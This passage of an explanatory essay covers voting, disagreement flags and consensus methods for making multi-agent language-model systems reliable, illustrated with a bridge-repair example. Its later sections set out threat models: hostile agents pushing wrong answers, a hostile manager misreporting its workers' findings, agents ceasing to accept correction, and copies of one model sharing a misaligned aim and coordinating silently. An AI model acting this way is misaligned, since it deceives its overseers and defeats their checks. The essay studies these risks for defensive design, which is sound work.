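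However, trees that split the problem differently can be compared only by their final answers. If each of three bridge trees has a 23% chance of a mistake and any mistake makes its answer wrong, the majority is wrong 13.5% of the time. Voting on each agent's work within a single tree is far more accurate if errors are independent, but it can't detect a faulty split. A designer could do both by running three replicas of every agent in each of three trees, but this would take 117 agents instead of the 13 in a single tree.

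## Using disagreement as an alarm

A manager needs at least three replicas to correct an error by majority vote, but two are enough to flag a disagreement. If a question has one right answer and two replicas answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong, though the manager can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

Engineers have built duplicated computers, for example to run telephone exchanges. A mismatch between the two copies reveals a fault, but a separate procedure has to locate it. A computer with three copies can drop the one that loses a vote and go on comparing the other two. Dropping the faulty copy makes sense for hardware, because a broken part usually stays broken. A replica of a language model that makes a random error may well be right on the next subproblem, so a manager has less reason to drop it.

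### Detections and false alarms

Suppose again that shared errors affect 1% of subproblems and that each replica errs independently on 5% of the rest. Suppose also that independent errors never coincide, so two wrong replicas give two different wrong answers. A manager runs three replicas and raises a flag unless all three agree. The chance of a flag is

0.99 × (1 − 0.95³) = 14.1%

A single agent would be wrong on 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.95% of subproblems. The flags catch all of its independent errors but none of the shared ones, or 4.95 / 5.95 = 83% of the total. The replicas agree on the other 85.9% of subproblems. They are wrong together on 1% of all subproblems, so a unanimous answer is wrong 0.01 / 0.859 = 1.2% of the time.

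Flags are therefore frequent. In the bridge tree, 1 − 0.859^13 = 86% of runs raise at least one flag, and the average run raises 1.8. A tree of 364 agents averages about 51. A person or another agent has to resolve each flag. In 65% of flagged cases the first replica's answer is right, so the flag is a false alarm if the manager would otherwise have used that answer.

Two replicas would catch the same 83% of errors and flag only 9.7% of subproblems. The third replica mainly helps settle the disagreement. In 95% of the flagged cases two of the three agree, and since wrong answers never match in this example, those two are right. The table compares several rules, assuming that further checking always finds the right answer and that managers catch no other errors.

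| Rule | Subproblems sent for checking | Wrong answers left | At least one mistake among 13 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica, no checking | 0% | 5.95% | 55% |
| Three replicas, accept a majority, no checking | 0% | 1.7% | 20% |
| Three replicas, check only if all three differ | 0.7% | 1.0% | 12% |
| Three replicas, check every disagreement | 14.1% | 1.0% | 12% |
| Two replicas, check every disagreement | 9.7% | 1.0% | 12% |

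Checking only three-way splits catches errors with few checks, but only if wrong answers never coincide. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong replicas always agree, so three-way splits never occur. A two-to-one majority is then wrong 5% of the time, about four times as often as a unanimous answer. For questions with few possible answers, a manager should therefore treat any disagreement as a reason to check.

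Real teams can disagree far more often than this. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks, typically with teams of three, five or seven open models such as Llama, Mistral and GPT-OSS. In most tasks the agents first answered independently, and if their answers differed, they discussed the question for up to four more rounds. Using first-round disagreement as the alarm would have flagged 89.2% of the debates that ended in a wrong answer, but also 61.0% of those that ended in a right one. Teams that agreed at once were right 82.1% of the time. With so many right answers flagged, the alarm would have saved little work on these questions, which were hard for the models.

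### Deciding whether two texts disagree

These rates also depend on how a manager compares the answers, which is hard when the reports are free text.

Researchers at the University of Oxford published an influential method for this, called semantic entropy, in 2024. It groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. The model answers the same question several times, and a language model judges for each pair of answers whether each implies the other. If both do, they go into the same group. With p₁, p₂ and so on as the shares of answers in each group, the simplest version of the score is

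−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Five answers that all mean 60 tonnes score 0, however they are worded. Three answers of 60 tonnes and two of 180 score 0.97, and five answers with five different meanings score 2.32. The manager flags the answers when their score passes a chosen limit. Later variants grade how similar two answers are instead of sorting them into groups, or estimate the score from the model's internal activity while it writes a single answer, which avoids repeated runs. All these methods measure how much a model's answers vary, so a mistake the model makes every time scores as low as a correct answer.

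Requiring implication in both directions makes some harmless differences look like errors. "The foundations sank 8 millimetres" implies "the foundations sank less than a centimetre", but not the reverse, so two correct reports go into different groups. A looser rule that accepts implication in just one direction would group them together. But "the piers can take heavy lorries" implies "the piers can take heavy lorries if pier 3 passes its test", so the looser rule would also group a report that dropped the condition with one that kept it, and the manager would see no disagreement.

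Another approach converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats two texts as equivalent if their embeddings are close enough. This takes little computing, but dropping a "not" or "if" may move an embedding only slightly. The distance limit determines whether the check more often misses real disagreements or flags harmless differences in wording.

In the example with three replicas, if the comparison wrongly reports a disagreement in 5% of the cases where all three agree, the share of subproblems flagged rises from 14.1% to 18.4%, and 93% of runs of the bridge tree raise at least one flag. If it instead overlooks 10% of the real differences, the flags catch 75% of a single agent's errors, down from 83%. A brief that asks for a figure in a stated unit, with a stated tolerance, avoids most of these mistakes.

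### Which votes deserve a check

Each check takes time or money, so a manager with many replicas might check only close votes. Krishnamaneni and Kurni examined this rule in their nine-worker model, where the evidence is misleading in one case in ten and each worker errs 20% of the time in the other cases. A verifier can replace the majority's answer with its own, which is wrong 2% of the time whether or not the evidence is misleading.

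The table shows how often the majority is wrong for each possible split, calculated from the model's settings. Misleading evidence makes each worker err 80% of the time in the middle column and 90% of the time in the last.

| Vote | Majority wrong (80%) | Majority wrong (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6 to 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7 to 2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8 to 1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9 to 0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

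When misleading evidence makes workers err 80% of the time, lopsided votes are as common in misleading cases as in ordinary ones. Evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, so a lopsided majority is wrong about 10% of the time. Close majorities are wrong more often because workers also err by chance. Checking votes of 5 to 4 and 6 to 3, which make up 26% of cases, lowers the error rate from 11.6% to 7.9%. Checking the same number of cases at random lowers it only to 9.1%.

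At 90% the pattern reverses. All nine workers are wrong together in 0.9⁹ = 39% of the misleading cases, but all nine are right in only 0.8⁹ = 13% of the ordinary ones. The chance that a unanimous answer is wrong is therefore

(0.1 × 0.387) / (0.1 × 0.387 + 0.9 × 0.134) = 24.3%

Checking close votes now lowers the error rate only from 11.8% to 10.0%, while checking the same number of cases at random lowers it to 9.4%. Checking the cases with the greatest expected gain, starting with unanimous votes, lowers it to 6.7%.

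A designer rarely knows which column applies. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest finding out by running the system on questions with known answers and recording how often the majority is wrong at each vote split. A manager that checks only disagreements will not detect unreliable unanimous answers.

The benefit also depends on a verifier that the misleading evidence doesn't fool. If the verifier is always wrong in the misleading cases, checking every vote raises the error rate from 11.6% to 11.8%. The best rule that Krishnamaneni and Kurni tried for such a verifier checks only 5-to-4 votes and lowers the error rate to 10.4%. These figures are exact calculations on made-up votes, without any language model.

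In experiments with language models, too, new evidence helped more than extra opinions. Pitre and colleagues compared teams that differed in only one respect. Access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts, while going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. An agent resolving a flag about the bridge will probably do more good by opening the inspection records than by giving a fourth opinion on the same summary.

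### Finding the step where the reasoning parts

A checker can also save effort by reading only the part of the work that caused the disagreement. AgentAuditor, the system described in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, works this way:

1. It cuts each agent's written reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps whose embeddings are similar, so that the agents share a path as long as they reason alike. Where they differ, the path splits into branches.
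3. At each split, a language model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It judges facts, logic, the problem's constraints and any unsupported assumptions, and picks a branch.
4. The system follows that branch to the next split, and so on to a final answer. It can keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

The researchers trained the auditor on examples that paired a right branch with a wrong one and varied the number of supporters for each, so that it couldn't succeed just by choosing the more popular branch. In one arithmetic problem about pizza, it rejected one branch for mixing quantities from pizzas of different sizes and another for counting a person who wasn't in the problem.

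Averaged over four kinds of agent team and four sets of questions, AgentAuditor was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, AgentAuditor found the right answer on 65% of school mathematics problems and 82% of competition problems, compared with 7% and 73% for a language model that judged the complete solutions. AgentAuditor also read and wrote fewer tokens per question, 973 compared with 1,762 for that judge.

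It also overturned 2.7% of correct majorities on the school problems and 8.3% on the competition problems. If the majority is right on 84% of questions, overturning 2.7% of those lowers accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, which cancels part of the gain. The advantage also shrank as the models improved. On the school problems, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. All the models tested were small, so larger ones might gain even less.

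If two replicas working on the bridge interpret "the load" differently, an audit would find the step where their work diverges. But both calculations are sound, so the auditor also needs the town's question to tell which interpretation the town wants.

### A second person when a person and an AI differ

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a rule for decisions that need a person's approval. A person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. The "tree" in the name is a decision tree, not a hierarchy of agents.

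If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, all independently, the rule gives the right answer in three situations. The first person and the AI are both right, or exactly one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. The chance of a right answer is

hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h)

The rule always needs one person, and a second only after a disagreement, so it needs 2 − [hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)] people on average. A majority vote among three people who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time. It needs 2.32 people on average if the third votes only when the first two disagree. The table shows the hybrid rule's results with the same people.

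| AI alone | Hybrid rule | People consulted |
|---|---|---|
| 70.0% | 86.4% | 1.38 |
| 80.0% | 89.6% | 1.32 |
| 90.0% | 92.8% | 1.26 |
| 95.0% | 94.4% | 1.23 |

If the AI is as accurate as the people, the rule matches the accuracy of the three-person vote with about 43% less human work. Once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time, the rule is less accurate than the AI alone, because the two people sometimes wrongly overrule it.

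Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing sets of human and machine judgments on skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal rearrest. In all six, it was more accurate than the three-person vote, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. The machine alone was more accurate than the rule in all six. The rule is therefore useful when people want a person to approve every decision, or when nobody yet knows how accurate the machine is on a new kind of question. The judgments came from earlier studies, so the results don't show how people would behave if they knew that an AI was also answering.

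The AI's answer usually comes from a probability, and the designer can choose how high that probability must be to count as a yes. If the AI never answers yes, the final answer is yes only when both people answer yes. If it always answers yes, one person's yes is enough. For the bridge, the town should require a high probability.

In a delegation tree, the rule would require a person to answer every subproblem before seeing the AI's answer, which would undo most of the saving from delegation. It works better for the final answer and a few dangerous subproblems than for all 13 jobs.

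### Checks between subproblems

Comparing figures from different branches of the tree may expose a mistake in a brief, which running replicas of the same job can't do. Suppose the worker studying the soil under the foundations needs the heaviest load that can press on them, and uses 180 tonnes of lorries on the main span, but the loads manager has reported 60 tonnes. A program that compares the two figures can flag the mismatch.

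Such checks can also catch conflicts in which no single agent is wrong. If every report must state how many lanes it assumes will reopen, a program can detect that the loads manager assumed one and the ground manager assumed two. In the example with three replicas, if checks between subproblems exposed half of the shared errors, the share of a single agent's errors caught would rise from 83% to 92%, and the error rate of unanimous answers would fall from 1.2% to 0.6%.

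A failed comparison between two branches leaves the same doubt as two chronometers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* shows how overlapping checks can locate the fault. Its example is a proof that the sum of two even numbers, n and m, is even:

1. Since n is even, n = 2k for some whole number k.
2. Since m is even, m = 2j for some whole number j.
3. Therefore n + m = 2k + 2j = 2(k + j + 1).
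4. So n + m is even.

Step 3 has an error, because the sum should be 2(k + j). The conclusion is still true, so voting on it would not reveal the error. Four agents each check one step. Three more check whether groups of steps fit together: steps 1 to 3, steps 2 to 4, and steps 1 and 4.

Suppose the agents checking steps 1 and 2 approve them, but those checking steps 3 and 4 can't reach a verdict, and the check of steps 2 to 4 runs out of time. A passed check clears every step it covers, so when the check of steps 1 and 4 passes, step 4 is sound. The check of steps 1 to 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are sound, the fault must be in step 3. If the agent checking step 2 had also reached no verdict, we could not have told from the failed check whether the fault was in step 2 or step 3. A failed check locates a fault only when all the other steps it covers are known to be sound.

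The paper simulates large networks of such checks. In one simulation, each check covered four claims, each claim belonged to three checks, and 70% of the claims were true. At first, 20% of the messages about claims gave no verdict. Repeated exchanges lowered this to 9.5% for true claims and 12.9% for false ones, which are harder to settle because a failed check gives less information. In another simulation, which used a simpler check, arranging the checks in many short loops left up to 4.7 times as many claims unresolved as theory predicts for networks without such loops. A designer should therefore avoid groups of checks that all depend on one another's results.

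All of this assumes that a check may be inconclusive but is never wrong. That is reasonable for a program that verifies formal proofs or compares two figures, but much less so for a language model that judges whether two reports fit together. A wrong pass would be especially harmful because it would clear several claims at once. The paper excludes confident mistakes and shared errors from its theory for now, so its thresholds don't apply to most checks on free text.

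### Discussion before the comparison

Letting replicas talk to each other before they answer can improve their answers, but it can also remove the disagreement that the manager needs to see.

There is decent evidence that debate improves accuracy. In the AgentAuditor experiments, agents that debated and then voted were right on 56.3% of questions on average, compared with 53.2% for a plain vote among independent runs of one model. The debating agents did better on three of the four question sets and slightly worse on the fourth, a test of general knowledge. In the tests by Pitre and colleagues, the majority was right in 38.7% of debates after the first round, and the final answer was right in 55.8%. Some of that gain may come from agents that gave no answer at first, since 46% of debates contained at least one reply with no answer.

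Debate can also make answers worse. On questions of ethical judgment, discussion led a correct majority to the wrong answer in 12.3% of debates and corrected a mistaken majority in only 3.3%. Pitre and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, in which debate lowered accuracy because agents gave up right answers after reading others' replies. Discussion probably works best when an argument or a document can show which answer is right, as in mathematics.

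Teams that agreed in the first round were right 82.1% of the time, while those that needed further rounds were right 46.4% of the time. A manager that sees only the final answers can't tell which teams agreed from the start, so it loses this warning that an answer may be wrong.

Agents that were right but outnumbered usually lost. With three agents, a correct minority prevailed in 7.9% of debates, and the majority overruled it in 11.4%. With seven agents, the figures were 2.5% and 17.7%. Larger groups therefore suppressed more of the disagreement that should have signaled an error, and some reached a false consensus.

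The agents' stated confidence cannot replace the lost signal. On average, it rose by 10.5 points out of 100 in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. Final confidence was 89 for wrong teams and 93 for right ones, a gap too small for a manager to rely on.

A manager can keep both benefits by having each replica commit to an answer before any discussion and raising flags based on those first answers. Discussion is then one way to resolve a flag, and the flag stays on record.

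Pitre and colleagues also trained a program to predict, after each round of a debate, whether a particular kind of failure would begin in the next round. They trained it on 304 debates, half of which ended with the right answer and half with a wrong one. The program received only information from the agents' answers and stated confidence, such as how evenly the group was split and who had changed sides.

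| Failure predicted | Share of warnings that were correct | Share of failures predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without checking | 60% | 69% |
| Disagreement never properly resolved | 52% | 70% |
| No recovery after an agent gave no answer | 88% | 74% |

Premature agreement occurred in 44% of the debates, so a program that warned in every debate would have been right 44% of the time. The trained program did better, but it also warned in about 36% of the debates without that failure. For the last kind of failure, a simple rule that warns whenever an agent gives no answer did almost as well as the trained program. It predicted 92% of the failures, and 74% of its warnings were correct.

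A warning also doesn't mean that the answer will be wrong. The labelled failures were split almost evenly between debates that ended right and wrong, because the researchers chose equal numbers of each and a language model labelled the failures without knowing the outcomes. When the model labelled premature agreement twice, the two sets of labels matched in 81% of debates. The researchers suggest responding to each warning differently, for instance by checking the evidence when a team is about to agree too early, but they have not tested whether this improves the final answers.

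## Voting when there is no single right answer or a replica may be hostile

A majority vote works only if correct replicas give the same answer. Suppose the town accepts that the main span is too weak and asks how to strengthen it. One replica proposes steel plates under the deck, another proposes an extra support in the river, and a third proposes carbon-fibre strips along the beams. All three plans might work, but no two match, so a vote that counts matching answers would find no majority and the system would flag a disagreement on nearly every run.

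A replica may also be hostile, meaning that it tries to get a bad answer accepted. Random mistakes often scatter over many wrong answers, but a hostile replica can pick one wrong answer, argue for it and respond to the other replicas' objections. Paul Christiano's *Reliability amplification* (2016) discusses both difficulties.

### Three agents and an approval vote

Christiano hoped to build a capable AI system in repeated rounds. Each round combines many copies of a fast, weak agent into a slower and stronger system, a step he called capability amplification, and then trains a new fast agent to behave like that system. In his crude model, each agent works against its users with probability ε and is otherwise aligned. If one bad agent is enough to make the combined system bad, ten agents that are each bad 1% of the time produce a bad result about 10% of the time. The failure rate compounds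 over rounds, so with ten agents per round, an initial rate of one in a million reaches about 10% after five rounds and 63% after six.

Reliability amplification is meant to bring the failure rate back down between rounds:

1. Sample three agents independently.
2. Let them talk for a while, after which each proposes an action.
3. Let each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

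The chance that two or more of the agents are bad is only about 3ε², so nearly all the risk comes from the 3ε chance that exactly one is. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the post in his Alignment Newsletter, calculated that the vote then helps only if a good proposal wins more than two thirds of the time. Choosing at random would pick the bad proposal a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to ε.

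If r is the chance that the bad proposal wins against two good agents, the failure rate after the vote is about 3εr + 3ε². The table shows this rate for ε = 1%.

| Chance that one bad agent gets its way (r) | Failure rate after the vote |
|---|---|
| one third (random choice) | 1.0% |
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 0% | 0.03% |

Christiano hoped that aligned agents could recognise each other, or recognise good actions, more often than chance. If they always can, the failure rate falls to the order of ε², as in an ordinary majority vote among independent replicas. He called this basically the best case and expected that the vote would more often cut failures only by a constant factor. Repeating the vote can make up for the smaller reduction. With r = 10%, three layers of votes among 27 agents reach the same 0.03% failure rate as one perfect vote among three.

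### Three differences from ordinary redundancy

Redundant computation usually relies on there being one correct result. In Christiano's example of what goes wrong without one, an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad answer. If the agents with good answers can't agree with each other, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and no procedure can push the failure rate below 1%. Counting matches doesn't help, because two of three such agents give the same answer only 3% of the time, and 1% of those matches are on the bad answer. The agents have to negotiate a common answer, which requires judging answers they would not have given themselves.

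A system can avoid matching by having one agent propose a plan and several others approve or reject it. Suppose 1% of plans are bad, and each checker independently approves 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. If three checkers must all approve a plan, and a rejected plan leads to a fresh attempt, about 0.04% of accepted plans are bad, and the system needs 1.4 attempts per accepted plan on average. Like Christiano's vote, this relies on agents being able to tell good plans from bad. If the checkers couldn't, 1% of accepted plans would still be bad.

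The vote also requires agents of roughly equal ability. If the rare bad agent is a superintelligence and the good ones are ordinary people, it will probably have far more influence over the discussion than they do. Even if it can't get its own proposal accepted, it may affect the choice between the other two proposals. Good agents of equal ability can counteract this by preferring the better action, but a much more capable agent might favour a plan whose flaw they can't see.

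The last difference is that agents have less time to think about their own proposals when they must also argue about and criticise others'. Running three copies of a calculation triples the total work, but each copy does its job as before. Christiano didn't know whether anything could offset the agents' lost time.

### Long jobs need a shared plan

Voting on each action separately causes another problem when the actions depend on each other. Suppose three agents are managing the repair of the bridge over several months. One proposes closing a lane first, because it plans to fit the plates half a deck at a time. Another proposes surveying the river bed first, because it plans to add a new support. The group votes to close the lane, which commits it to the first agent's plan. If that agent later goes bad, the other two can't replace it, because only that agent had the reason for closing the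 lane first and the steps that should follow.

Christiano concluded that the agents must agree on a shared version of their private thinking, so that any of them can continue the work. It would also be enough for each pair to be able to agree on a version, if the third agent could settle a later dispute between them. The Towers of Hanoi run avoided this problem because the position of the disks contained everything the next agent needed. An agent repairing a bridge needs reasons as well as the current state, and a written plan can omit some of those reasons.

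### Gaining capability and reliability together

The vote raises reliability but lowers capability, and combining agents does the opposite, so the plan works only if the two steps together increase both. Christiano wrote R for the factor by which the vote raises reliability and Δ for the capability lost in the vote, and R′ and Δ′ for the reliability lost and capability gained by combining agents.

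Suppose a designer does a rounds of combining and b rounds of voting. Reliability holds steady if b × log R = a × log R′, because the factors multiply. Capability rises if a × Δ′ is greater than b × Δ. Substituting the first condition into the second gives Christiano's condition:

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

If combining agents multiplies failures by ten and a vote divides them by three, each round of combining needs about 2.1 votes to bring failures back to their previous level. Each round must therefore add more than 2.1 times as much capability as one vote removes. The combining procedure must also use little enough compute to be practical in training.

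The prospects are much better if the vote really cuts ε to the order of ε². Suppose failures grow tenfold in each round of combining, and three rounds more than make up for the capability that one vote removes. The vote cuts the failure rate from ε to 3ε², and the three rounds then raise it to 3,000ε², which is lower than ε whenever ε is below 1 in 3,000. A system that started below that threshold would get both stronger and safer. Christiano considered the general condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". He added that without a solution, cascading failures could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

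The need is less pressing when the system learns from rewards instead of by imitation. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an overseer that goes bad 1% of the time changes them by only about 0.01 on average, so an agent still has good reason to avoid very bad actions.

### When failure depends on the question

Shah objected in the comments that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every input. On questions where an agent usually fails, the vote would raise the failure rate, as would any majority vote among replicas that are wrong more than half the time.

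Christiano agreed that his definition requires a benign agent to be benign on all inputs. Shah suggested that the vote must then protect against a change in the agent's motivation that might not depend on the question, such as no longer accepting correction from people. But he didn't see why such a change would be all or nothing and unrelated to the input. If the agent starts with inputs so small that it always behaves well, voting has no failure rate to reduce. Shah wrote in the newsletter that he was confused about what the technique was protecting against, and a week later he wrote that he was still confused about this.

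Christiano's companion post *Security amplification*, also from 2016, addresses failures that depend on the input. It aims to make bad inputs harder to find. He preferred this to measuring how common bad inputs are, because if finding one is exponentially difficult, nobody will come across one in practice. He proposed meta-execution, in which no agent sees the whole input. Each agent looks at a small piece and decides how to combine it with others, and many agents together carry out the reasoning.

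In his example, an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, the agent receives a message like "the sentence with this list of words", and a separate copy of the agent has read each word and can answer questions about it. Together, the agents can work out what the sentence means without any one of them reading the phrase. Shah summarised another precaution, in which an agent writes several wordings of each subquestion and chooses one at random.

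Choosing the wording at random turns a certain failure into an occasional one, which a vote can make rarer. If one wording in twenty triggers the failure, an agent fails 5% of the time. Three replicas that choose their wordings separately would give a bad majority only 0.7% of the time, if the other answers are good and agree. If the manager chooses one wording and sends it to all three, the rate stays at 5%.

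Arguments that persuade when they shouldn't are harder to deal with. An agent could judge abstractly whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and then judge whether its own steps were reasonable. Christiano noted that an argument might still seem convincing at every such level, in which case repeating the method would never help. But he couldn't construct a plausible example, and thought that such an argument might well be convincing for good reasons.

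He later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for criticisms of his research, awarded $3,000 to the commenter eric_langlois for a point about security amplification. According to one comment in that discussion, meta-execution can carry out any computation a computer can, so the system may be vulnerable to hostile inputs even if each agent in it is hard to corrupt. Meta-execution would probably also make misread briefs more common. An agent that sees the town's question a few words at a time would have trouble noticing that the town needs the peak load.

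### Majority votes inside HCH

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, proposed voting for a different reason. She considered an AI that predicts how a person would answer each question in HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves. Suppose the person's answers to two questions always add up to 1, but the AI doesn't know which is 0 and which is 1, so its best prediction gives each answer an even chance of being either. If a program samples the two answers separately and adds them, it gets 0 a quarter of the time and 2 another quarter, although the person's answers would never add up to either.

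Each prediction is reasonable, but the combination is wrong. Taylor gave up on predicting large trees exactly. She suggested treating the tree as a collaboration among clones whose traits vary slightly, within what the AI considers possible. Because local errors could still propagate through such a tree, she proposed sampling several answers to a question and taking the majority. Christiano told her he was optimistic that such a tree would be useful.

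Voting makes the clones' answers more consistent, but it can't supply knowledge that the AI lacks. If the AI thinks Bob's favourite colour is blue with probability 70% and green with probability 30%, two clones name the same colour 58% of the time. Two majority votes, each among nine clones, agree 82% of the time, but Bob may still prefer green.

### Agreement with traitors in the group

Computer scientists had studied hostile members long before language models. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in 1980 that a group can be sure of reaching agreement only if it has more than three times as many members as traitors. Lamport, Shostak and Pease named this the Byzantine generals problem in 1982, after generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. For N members and B traitors, the condition is

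N ≥ 3B + 1

Three members can't reliably agree if one of them is a traitor. If the second tells the first "yes" but the third claims the second told it "no", the first can't tell whether the second is sending conflicting messages or the third is lying. If members can sign their messages so that nobody else can alter or forge them, the third can't misreport what the second said, and the bound no longer applies.

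A majority vote needs only 2B + 1 replicas to outvote B hostile ones if the good replicas give the same answer and an honest manager counts the votes. The Byzantine bound is stricter because the members have nobody they can trust to count the votes. It assumes that everyone can message everyone else, that members act in step, and that messages arrive intact from a known sender. It guarantees only that some procedure will bring the loyal members to agreement if they follow it, and they may agree on something false.

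Where some members can't communicate directly, the classical theory also requires the number of traitors to be less than half the number of members one would have to remove to split the network. Thirteen agents that can all message each other could cope with four traitors. If the same agents are arranged as the bridge tree, removing the loads manager cuts off its three workers, so the theory guarantees nothing if even one agent is a traitor. A hostile manager can misreport what its workers found, and no other agent hears from them.

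### Do language models reach agreement?

Language-model agents often fail to agree even when all of them cooperate. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number that it had no reason to prefer. In each of up to 50 rounds, every agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

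Only 41.6% of 600 runs with no hostile agents succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Merely warning the larger model that hostile agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

This is the simplest form of Christiano's problem of many good answers. The agents only had to agree on one of their starting numbers, yet most groups failed. A short program that picks the middle number would have succeeded every time, so designers should leave as little of this negotiation to the agents as possible.

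In experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, success collapsed when one hostile agent was added to eight honest ones. The group almost never settled on a wrong value, but it repeatedly ran out of time. The hostile agents had to send everyone the same message, which made them weaker than the traitors of the classical theory. With one to three of them, the group was also large enough to satisfy the bound. The experiments covered only one hostile strategy and two sizes of one model family.

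*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tests whether an old method for reaching agreement despite hostile agents works on language models. The experiments combined fifteen honest agents with a growing number of hostile ones, all running on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. The hostile agents moved their own numbers towards the top or bottom of the range to keep the honest agents from agreeing. The bound allows for up to seven hostile agents in this setup, but the groups often failed with far fewer.

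The remedy is a filter from classical theory. Before an agent chooses its next number, a program removes the highest and lowest proposals it has received, as many from each end as there are hostile agents. In the main test, the filter raised the success rate to about 100%. The table comes from a version in which the program wasn't given the number of hostile agents and always removed six proposals from each end. Each figure is from only ten runs.

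| Hostile agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter helped even without hostile agents, probably because it left each agent with a narrow cluster of numbers to choose from. Giving unfiltered groups more time did not help much, and with six hostile agents, no unfiltered group agreed after 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The filter also kept working with more than the seven hostile agents that theory allows. However, these agents behaved in the way it was built to counter, and Anand and Pappas expect that a more sophisticated opponent could defeat it. In a network where only some agents could communicate, groups within the theoretical limit on hostile agents agreed so often without the filter that it added little.

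Replicas can still agree on a wrong answer. If four replicas report loads of 60, 60, 60 and 180 tonnes and only the 180 is correct, the program discards the correct figure when it removes the highest and lowest values. The method also works only on answers that can be sorted, so it can't be used on repair plans, which have no highest or lowest.

Scoring the plans avoids this problem. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which several agents propose answers in parallel and others score them. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the scores, which a few extreme scores can't move far. If four evaluators give a plan 7, 8, 8 and 9 and a hostile one gives it 0, the average falls to 6.4 but the median stays at 8. The method works as long as most evaluators are honest. Designs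 with a single leader are more fragile, because a hostile leader can waste a round before the group replaces it, and a majority may accept a mediocre leader's answer when another agent has a better one.

### Copies of one model can fail together

All of these methods assume a limit on how many members are hostile. Christiano's vote also assumes that each agent goes bad independently. Copies of one model fit these assumptions badly because they all run on the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A commenter on *Reliability amplification* made the same point, that combining three identical agents isn't useful.

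Copies of a model could fail together on purpose as well as by accident. If training gave the model an aim that conflicts with what its users want, every copy would have that aim. Copies that reason alike would also tend to make the same decision in the same situation, so they might act together without communicating. The experiments on agreement don't test this, because the researchers assigned the hostile role to only a few agents.

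Replicas from unrelated models protect a vote against hostile agents better than copies of one model do. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of being hostile. With four replicas from four unrelated models, the chance that two or more are hostile, which is more than the Byzantine bound allows, is about 0.06%. With four copies of one model, the chance is 1%, the same as for a single agent, and using forty copies would not lower it.

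Mixing models helps only if the manager uses the votes well. In a majority vote, two hostile copies of one model would still outvote a replica of an unrelated model. If the manager instead sends every disagreement to a person who judges it correctly, a hostile answer gets through only if both models are hostile and give the same answer. If each model independently has a 1% chance of being hostile, that happens at most 0.01% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, since models from different companies may share aims as well as mistakes.
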